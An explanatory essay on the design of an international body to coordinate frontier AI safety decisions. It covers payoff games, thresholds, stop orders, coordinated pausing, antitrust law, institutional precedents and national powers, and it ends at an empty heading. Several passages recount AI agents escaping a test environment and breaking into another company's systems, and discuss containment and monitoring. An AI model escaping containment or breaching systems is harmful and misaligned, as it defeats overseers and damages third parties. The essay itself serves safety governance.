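# Designing an international body to coordinate safety decisions among AI developers

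## What such a body would decide, and what exists now

An international body for AI safety decisions would be a permanent organisation in which governments, AI companies or both jointly decide when a powerful AI system needs extra safeguards, when work on it must stop, and when that work may continue. No organisation does this at the end of 2026. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, train the most capable models, and each answers to its own board and the law of its home country. The term "frontier developers" covers these companies and any state project training models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

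Calls for coordination grew in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees of AI developers, one chief executive, several hundred scientists and a group of heads of government have since asked for some form of joint control. They do not all want the same thing, and most have left the design open.

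### Why one developer hesitates to slow down alone

A developer that slows down loses customers and its lead, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower chance of a serious accident. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the table below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The numbers are illustrative, and developer A's comes first in each cell.

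| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing ahead. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing. The table applies equally well to the United States and China. According to Axios, American developers and policymakers fear that slowing alone would let China take the lead, because its open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are catching up.

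An agreement with inspections changes the payoffs. Suppose that A and B have both promised to slow down, that inspectors catch a breach with probability *q*, and that each caught breach carries a penalty of *F*. Racing is then worth 4 − *qF* against a developer that slows and 2 − *qF* against one that races. Slowing becomes the better choice in both cases when *qF* exceeds 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must catch more than half of all breaches. If they catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed 10, which is more than any payoff in the game, so heavy fines cannot make up for weak inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, puts verification first for a similar reason. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.

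The numbers in the table are less certain. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, compares the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. If he is right, a developer that races alone shares in the disaster, and 4 is far too high a payoff for it. If the payoff is 2.5 instead, A does best to slow down if B slows down and to race if B races. If A thinks the chance that B will slow down is *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A body with no power to punish could solve it if it gave each developer good enough evidence about the other.

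Some safety work may not need an agreement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that developers invest less in safety than their own interests warrant (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that the recent security incidents were mostly engineering failures and do not point to an existential risk (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). On his view, each company has enough reason to fix its own test environments, and the case for an international body is weaker.

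Companies' actions in 2026 fit neither game neatly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause training, and Anthropic took on embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. So developers do sometimes hold back alone, but OpenAI paused after a failure of its own, and Anthropic's evaluators do not by themselves slow anything down. Neither case is strong evidence of whether a company would give up a year's lead because a rival's model looked dangerous.

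### Four decisions

The body's charter has to specify what its members will coordinate. Four decisions make up most of that, and a procedure that suits one can be useless for another.

The body would first have to set common capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability in a model at which agreed safeguards or decisions become due. One such threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Members can take months to set the thresholds and can do most of the work in public, since developers need to know them in advance. The test questions should stay secret so that nobody trains a model to pass them. A threshold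 places little burden on a developer until one of its models reaches it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, in a comment Mowshowitz reprints, expects new models every couple of weeks that significantly raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment. If members revised the list of thresholds only every few years, it would fall out of date at that pace.

Incident warnings need to go out within hours. If agents have escaped from one company's test environment, other companies need to know which weakness they used before the same thing happens to them. But a warning can also do harm. The agents in the Hugging Face case exploited a previously unknown software flaw, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026), and a public notice on the first day would have revealed that flaw to attackers. A warning therefore has to go to a small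 group first and the public later. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, told Stokel-Walker in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that detecting incidents and sharing information about them is where international action might be achievable. That is plausible because a developer that shares a warning risks embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits but can usually keep working.

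A stop order is an instruction to a developer to halt a training run, a test or a release until stated conditions are met. The body may have only hours to decide when a model is already active outside its test environment, and weeks when the concern is a training run that has not begun. The evidence may have to stay secret, but the order itself often can't, because customers notice when a product disappears. No other decision costs the developer as much. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, as Biometric Update recounts in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026). Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. That order came from one government and concerned access rather than training, but it is still relevant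 to drafting a stop-order clause, because a narrow instruction became a total one when the company lacked the means to obey it narrowly.

Permission to resume is probably harder to give than a stop order. The body is in no hurry, while the developer loses money and ground every day. Suspicion can justify a halt, but lifting it takes evidence that the fault has been repaired. To get that evidence, reviewers must examine models and training methods that the developer hides from its competitors, which is a serious problem if those competitors sit on the body. A Google DeepMind researcher who signs as Xerxes, also in Mowshowitz's collection, writes that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will go on doing so when it matters. A charter that demanded proof of lasting good behaviour would therefore turn every stop order into a ban. One OpenAI employee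 who wants coordination fears this outcome, a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Conditions that reviewers can check, such as a rebuilt test environment that withstands a repeat of the attack, would avoid it, but they would not establish whether the system will keep behaving well when it matters.

### Who asked for what in 2026

Anthropic was the first of the developers to act. On 4 June, according to Axios, it called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development and disclosed that its model wrote more than 80% of its code.

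On 28 July, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not specify a body, its members or its powers. The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), counted 1,134 names at the launch, and Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* (2026) later put the figure at nearly 1,400. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

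The signatories are senior, but they are a minority of the staff. Mowshowitz reproduces a tally, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, in which they make up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. They also disagree with one another. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, would rather see the developers design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained by contrast that the text understates the danger and that "security measures" will be no use against machines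 that improve themselves. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't help a drafter choose between designs.

Amodei's essay of September goes further into detail. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it. He says explicitly that he does not mean a halt to training. His plan has three steps:

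1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to arrange among themselves, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

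He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his follow-up in November, outlines legislation that includes testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. In it, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei has a stake in the outcome, and his plan reflects it. He wants pacing that preserves both the developers' commercial advantage and the United States' lead, and he would keep restricting the advanced chips that China can buy, as The Indian Express notes in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). To Beijing, that may look close to the cell of the table in which one side slows down and the other wins. The third step therefore needs to offer China something, but the outline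 of the plan does not specify what. Stokel-Walker writes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general idea but did not help fill in the details.

The most specific proposal for a new institution came in an open letter published on 13 October by scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. Press counts of the signatories vary, and the most exact is 463 experts from 34 countries, reported by dpa-AFX in *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026). The signatories first recommend that any organisation building or testing models with hacking abilities "air-gap" them by default, or cut them off from all outside networks. They also want an international body to standardise containment methods safe enough to allow models some connection to the internet. Developers would have to report containment failures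 to this body, which would keep a record of them, and the reports would eventually become public.

This would give the body much of the work on incidents but less of the work on thresholds, since a containment standard sets out how to contain a model but not the level of ability at which the rule begins to apply. The reception was cool, even though the three recommendations include no stop order. Henna Virkkunen, who heads technology policy at the European Commission, had said a few days earlier that the European Union's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, CNA reported. The Trump administration opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was meanwhile discussing an international council for technological stability, iXBT reported in *400 учёных потребовали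 международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026).

In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They also called for shared incident reporting, and the oversight body might have United Nations backing, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Regroup Playbook counts more than 30 countries that now support their declaration. In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). On 1 December the Hungarian technology minister urged the European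 Union to initiate a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* (2026).

Most of these requests concern testing, standards and incident reports. Very few people have asked for an international body with the power to stop a developer. Anthropic's call in June came closest, and its chief executive has since written against a pause.

### Models and basic terms

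Scholars had been proposing institutions for years before these appeals. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them by function into seven models. Three come up most often below. A standard setter coordinates policy and writes common rules, which members apply at home; the International Civil Aviation Organization does this for air travel. An inspectorate checks whether members keep to agreed limits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. Members of a joint laboratory do research together, as European states do in particle physics at CERN. The other four models are for building scientific consensus, building political consensus, responding to emergencies, and distributing the technology's benefits.

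A standard-setting body would be suited to defining thresholds. Deciding whether a developer may resume requires something like an inspectorate, because somebody has to examine the repaired system. A joint laboratory could halt its own training run without asking anyone, but it would solve the coordination problem only if the developers outside it joined or stopped. One organisation can combine functions, as Maas and Villalobos illustrate with the International Atomic Energy Agency's dual mandate. They also warn that governments have recently tended to extend existing institutions and to prefer non-binding agreements over treaties, which ought to lower expectations of a major new agency.

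A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. However strong its wording, it normally constrains companies only when a government that has joined applies it through national law. Many treaties create a plenary, a meeting of all members, and a secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare meetings, keep records and work for the organisation rather than for any one member. Governments can also cooperate without a treaty. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has no founding treaty and no secretariat of its own.

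### What exists in December 2026

| Body | Who takes part | Can it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity | No. It assesses evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states, with companies and civil society attending | No. It is a forum for discussion |
| International network of national AI institutes | Government institutes; nine countries and the European Union founded it in 2024 | No. Its members compare and develop methods of testing |
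| World AI Cooperation Organization | States; China proposed it in 2025, with Shanghai as the likely seat | No such power in China's proposal, which concerns cooperation, development and governance |
| US-China dialogue on AI | The two governments | No. It provides a hotline for incident reports and further talks |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies; Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | No. Companies take part voluntarily |

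The United Nations bodies have the widest reach. The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to Stokel-Walker. But Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that the UN panel's findings do not yet have a formal route into the dialogue's negotiations. The Chinese-American hotline includes only two governments, but they are the two that matter most to frontier development. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote to his November essay.

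National and regional authorities hold binding power over developers. Biometric Update describes binding duties under Californian law and the European Union's AI Act, but a voluntary process at the US federal level. CNA notes that the accord Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September also has no formal enforcement mechanism. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes belong to "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them". If she is right, a new body could include nearly every country and still be unable to stop a training run.

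## Members: governments, companies or both

If a few companies and their host governments hold the power to slow or stop AI development, the body's charter can give votes to the companies, the governments or both. Each arrangement has a precedent.

| Arrangement | Who votes | What speaks for it | Main weakness | Older example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company association | Developers | They understand the systems and can start without a treaty | They are competitors, and the law limits what competitors may agree on | World Association of Nuclear Operators |
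| Treaty body | Governments | They can compel developers through national law | They rely on developers for much of their information | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Mixed body | Both | It combines expertise with legal force | Companies vote on rules for themselves | International Labour Organization |

### Companies alone

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to a safety association. It is a nonprofit that supports outside research through an AI Safety Fund, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very little is public about how the sharing works. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member in November 2025.

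Some developers also cooperate outside the Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. A body that decides whether to stop a release would need access to models before they are released.

Nuclear power companies have gone much further. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members run nearly every commercial nuclear plant in the world, including those in the United States, Russia and China. Its main tool is peer review. A team of experienced staff from other operators spends a few weeks at a plant, compares the work it observes with common performance standards and tells the managers where the plant falls short. WANO keeps the report confidential, so staff have less reason to hide faults from the reviewers.

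Before 2011, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) reviewed each plant about once every six years. Reviewers looked at how people ran the plant and largely left its design to national regulators, so they weren't there to find faults such as a sea wall that was too low. In 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. WANO's members responded by moving to a review at least every four years, with a follow-up visit about halfway through. They extended the reviews to cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents, spent fuel storage, some aspects of design, and operators' head offices. The reports stayed confidential, and WANO still cannot order anyone to shut down a reactor.

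AI developers could copy the method, but they would lack some of the conditions that make it work. A power company in Ohio doesn't compete with one in Japan, so its engineers can show a visitor nearly everything, whereas OpenAI's engineers would be showing their methods to a competitor, Anthropic. Nuclear operators also answer to national regulators, who can close a plant if peer pressure fails. With a review only every four years, several generations of AI models would go unreviewed. Amodei's embedded evaluators would avoid both the rivalry and the long gaps.

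### Coordinated pausing

Peer review finds faults, but it doesn't stop anybody. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that would. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
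3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The third step makes this more than good practice at one company. Because rivals stop too, a developer loses less by testing its own model honestly. But the rule could tempt a company that has fallen behind to report a danger in its own model in order to hold back the leader, so the evaluators would need to be independent of everyone.

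Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what commits a developer to pause. The last column gives Felstead's view of how American antitrust law applies to each.

| Version | What commits a developer | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Low, since the developers have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers to hire a third-party evaluator, tell one another about failures and pause | High |
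| Mutual auditor | A separate contract between each developer and the same auditor, who tells it to pause when its own model or another developer's fails | Lower, but one company's failure still cuts another's output |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, since the developers are obeying the law |

OpenAI paused voluntarily and on its own after the Hugging Face breach. Its founding charter also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but helping would need the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the arrangement could then count as an unlawful agreement. The charter doesn't define which rival would qualify or how close it must be, so the promise may never take effect.

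### The competition-law obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They usually condemn agreements to limit output without any weighing, which lawyers call illegality *per se*. A coordinated pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, argues Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

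Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

In the previous section's payoff table, developers keep a promise to slow down when inspection and penalties are strong enough. But a plaintiff would also use a pause's written commitment, duty to notify, inspections and penalties to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

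Sharing warnings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends their statement as a model for technical warnings about AI, but adds that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, so no exemption is necessary. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no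 need for a waiver to talk.

Some lawyers think a slowdown could be legal too. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He thinks the doctrine of "ancillary restraints", which allows restrictions that serve a legitimate joint effort, protects them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge blames the developers' wording. He says in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that they could have proposed common safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. But common protocols are also risky. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A shared AI safety standard would therefore have to leave each developer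 free to exceed it.

The officials' reply is convincing for warnings and joint tests, but much less so for a binding pause. Federal guidance doesn't stop private companies or state attorneys general from suing, and private plaintiffs who win can collect triple damages. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) already mentions a lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress. Fear of the law also discourages collaboration. Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers say their companies' lawyers are a central reason they don't collaborate more.

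A company association could start passing on warnings immediately, but a binding pause will probably need at least one government to require it. The idea of coordinated pausing came back in 2026, but no group of frontier developers has publicly signed an agreement to pause. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so verifiably, and in September Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether existing law was enough.

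### Governments alone

If only governments vote and they apply the rules through national law, the antitrust problem largely disappears. Felstead says the cleanest solution is an American law that requires developers to stop at set capability thresholds, but that it is also the least likely in the near term. A treaty body could also give a say to countries that have no frontier developer but would suffer from an accident.

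Companies could take part without a vote. Airlines have no vote in the International Civil Aviation Organization, but their trade association attends as an observer. An AI body could likewise let developers speak, submit evidence and comment on drafts.

Company interests can still influence a body in which only governments vote. At the International Maritime Organization, which writes the rules for shipping, some governments have put people from shipping companies on their delegations. Governments can also have money at stake. Global News reported that Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in its national AI company, Cohere, shortly before both signed the same safety declaration in November. A charter for a treaty body should therefore require delegates to disclose their employers, and governments to disclose their holdings in AI companies.

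### Both: the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has given votes to private groups since 1919. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. The government chooses the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. Delegates vote individually, so an employer delegate may vote against the government of their own country.

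A new labour convention needs two thirds of the votes cast. Governments have 50% of the votes, and employers and workers have 25% each. If every delegate votes and each group votes as a block, governments can pass a convention only with the support of employers or workers. Employers can't block a convention alone, but they can if just over one sixth of the government delegates join them. Once adopted, a convention binds only the states that ratify it.

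An AI charter that copied the ILO's voting rules but left out the third group would shift power toward developers. If governments had two votes for every one held by developers, they would have exactly the two thirds needed to pass a measure, and could overrule the developers only if every government delegate agreed. The two-thirds threshold is reasonable in the ILO partly because workers often want what employers oppose. An AI body would need a group with a similar interest in restraining developers, such as independent safety researchers, or the hospitals, banks and utilities that a rogue system might attack.

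The ILO's method of choosing delegates country by country wouldn't transfer well to AI developers. Every country has employers, but few have a frontier developer, so most countries would fill a developer's seat with a company that only uses AI. The frontier developers would do better to form one worldwide group and elect their delegates from it. The charter would need a measurable definition of a frontier developer, because otherwise the existing members would decide which rivals could join.

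The ILO writes general rules and does not vote on whether to close a particular factory. Developers could reasonably vote on thresholds that apply to all of them. But if the vote were on a stop order against one company, the other developers would have to abstain, because they would all gain from the order.

### The Paris call

Governments and companies signed the same declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The French presidency called it the first such declaration to include commitments from AI companies to support a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

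According to BetaKit, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Global News also lists Microsoft and Japan as supporters, though Japan is not on BetaKit's list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British prime minister and the US Treasury secretary also took part.

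ABC Color gives the fullest account of the promises:

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating risks, including cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a shared public repository.
- Signatories will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
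- Developers will disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, help qualified independent experts to evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The text helps most with sharing incident warnings. A common way of evaluating risk would also help members set thresholds, though the signatories haven't agreed on any thresholds yet. Developers promise to have an off switch, but no one else gets the right to order them to use it. None of the reported promises covers permission to resume.

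Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement, but that it would never work without enforcement and regulators to follow up. Libnanews also notes that the French communiqué has no timetable or sanctions. The criticism is fair for promises that are expensive to keep, such as switching off a profitable model, but it matters less for warnings, which cost a company far less. A bigger problem for warnings is that not every developer signed. If agents escape from a signatory's test environment by a route that also exists at Google, which did not sign, nothing in the call obliges the signatory to tell Google.

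### Who would represent the American companies

Most frontier developers are American, so an international body would depend heavily on how the United States organises them at home. In July the main proposals came from the heads of two developers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day, while Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. A public official could speak for the United States in a treaty body under Amodei's plan, whereas Hassabis's would put a partly private organisation between the government and that body.

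In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". At first, these developers would voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and other dangers. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger became serious enough. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives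 of open-source AI.

Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that several rivals, including Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But the comparison with FINRA holds only for the later, compulsory stage. American law makes nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public join FINRA, and FINRA can fine its members or expel them. Hassabis's body would begin as a testing service that developers could ignore. If it coordinated a slowdown at that stage, it would look much like the mutual auditor and carry the same antitrust risk.

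The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, asked less of them. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page text has four layers of control, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, how well they are aligned, and whether they break into systems they have no business in.
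2. An internal team checks that those controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and oversees the whole.

The signatories will also meet regularly to develop common standards, which might later become law. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as saying that the companies should press ahead and police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for neither a common, government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore pass its own audit, and nobody can compare the results. An international body would receive six separate reports, and no American institution could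 vouch for all of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Washington accord and the Paris call, but Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris call. A body of governments and companies that began with the signatories of either one would therefore lack at least one major American developer.

### Capture by companies, ignorance in governments

"Capture" means that an industry comes to control the body that is supposed to regulate it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want barriers that protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder, objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", The Indian Express reported. Gomez competes with those companies, but his objection has merit, because developers that vote on thresholds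 could make the rules too hard for newcomers or too easy for themselves. Hassabis's plan partly protects newcomers by exempting models below the frontier. It does less to prevent lenient rules, since the developers would provide most of the money and, at first, advise on the tests.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent capture by having more public than industry members on its board. Critics still worry that the public members' conflicts of interest can shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities. Having more public members is therefore a weak safeguard if nobody checks where board members worked before and where they go next.

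The opposite objection is that governments don't know enough to decide. Few people can test a frontier model properly, and Nguyen and colleagues write that this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Outside evaluators see a model only when its developer allows it, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Britain and Japan each run an institute that evaluates AI, and Britain's prime minister offered the British institute to the Paris effort. But even a well-staffed institute needs access to a model to judge it.

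Lack of knowledge is the easier problem to fix without giving companies a vote. A government can require access by law, hire evaluators at high salaries and borrow engineers from industry. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that money from outside the industry should pay for the standards that define "safe", developers should fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions should carry out the evaluations. Developers would promise money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The body would also need rules on conflicts of interest, to stop its evaluators from treating their work as a step towards a job with a developer.

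Evaluators with full access would hold secrets from every frontier developer, and Nguyen and colleagues expect them to be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. The risk of spying would be greater at an international body whose staff came from rival countries. The body could reduce this risk by leaving models and detailed findings with the developer or a national institute and sending members only a rating and the reasons they need to make a decision.

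The role of companies should depend on the decision. They have to belong to the warning network, because they will usually notice an escape first. They should help to draft thresholds, and they could vote on them if a third group balanced their votes. They shouldn't vote on stop orders. They also shouldn't vote on permission to resume, because the halted developer's rivals would gain from a longer halt. The halted developer should have the right to present its evidence and appeal, but independent reviewers should examine the repair and governments should cast the votes.

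## Powers that governments keep

Governments that vote for a stop order also have to carry it out, because the body can't shut down a data centre itself. When a government signs the charter, it therefore decides which of its powers the body may use or direct. The powers it keeps are its retained national authority, which usually includes the right to refuse a rule and to leave the body.

Governments can give an international body some powers and keep the rest, as they have done in some industries for decades. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes standards for pilots' licences, but only national authorities issue the licences.

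### A checklist for a draft charter

| Power | If the government keeps it | If the body gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | It can tighten its rules quickly, but developers may move to the country with the weakest ones | Every developer faces the same rules, but some governments must apply rules they opposed |
| Licensing developers | Officials who know the company decide, and they may favour a national champion | All developers face the same examiners, who may forbid a project that its home government wants |
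| Inspecting | Trade secrets stay in the country, but other members have to trust its reports | Members get independent evidence, but one spy among the inspectors could reach several developers |
| Punishing | Existing courts can fine or close a company and hear its appeal, but the government may choose not to act | One government can't excuse its own company, but the body has no police and still needs members to enforce a penalty |
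| Refusing a rule | Governments join more readily, but a rule may not apply where it matters most | Exceptions need the body's consent, so members will accept only weak rules or demand a veto |
| Leaving | It can escape a body that has gone wrong, and can threaten to leave to get its way | Departure needs the body's consent, so fewer parliaments will approve the charter, and a state can still ignore it |

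One principle for dividing powers is subsidiarity, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) defines as exercising authority at the lowest level at which it can function effectively. By this principle, licensing and punishment belong with national governments, which already have courts, police and legal authority over the developers. The case for national inspection is weaker, because a government's inspections of its own developers may be less credible to other countries. Hans Blix, when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its work to the regular inspection of a lift, and said that a sign saying the building's owner had inspected it might not have the same credibility.

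The payoff table in the first section gives another reason to treat inspection differently. In that table, whether a developer keeps a promise to slow down depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. A government that keeps both inspection and punishment controls both factors, and it may want its own developer to stay ahead. The body could help by taking over inspection alone. If its inspectors find a breach, other members can penalize the developer themselves, for instance by refusing to buy its products.

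The choices also affect one another. For example, if the body makes the rules but any member can refuse any rule at any time, the rules are in effect recommendations, even if the charter describes them as binding.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

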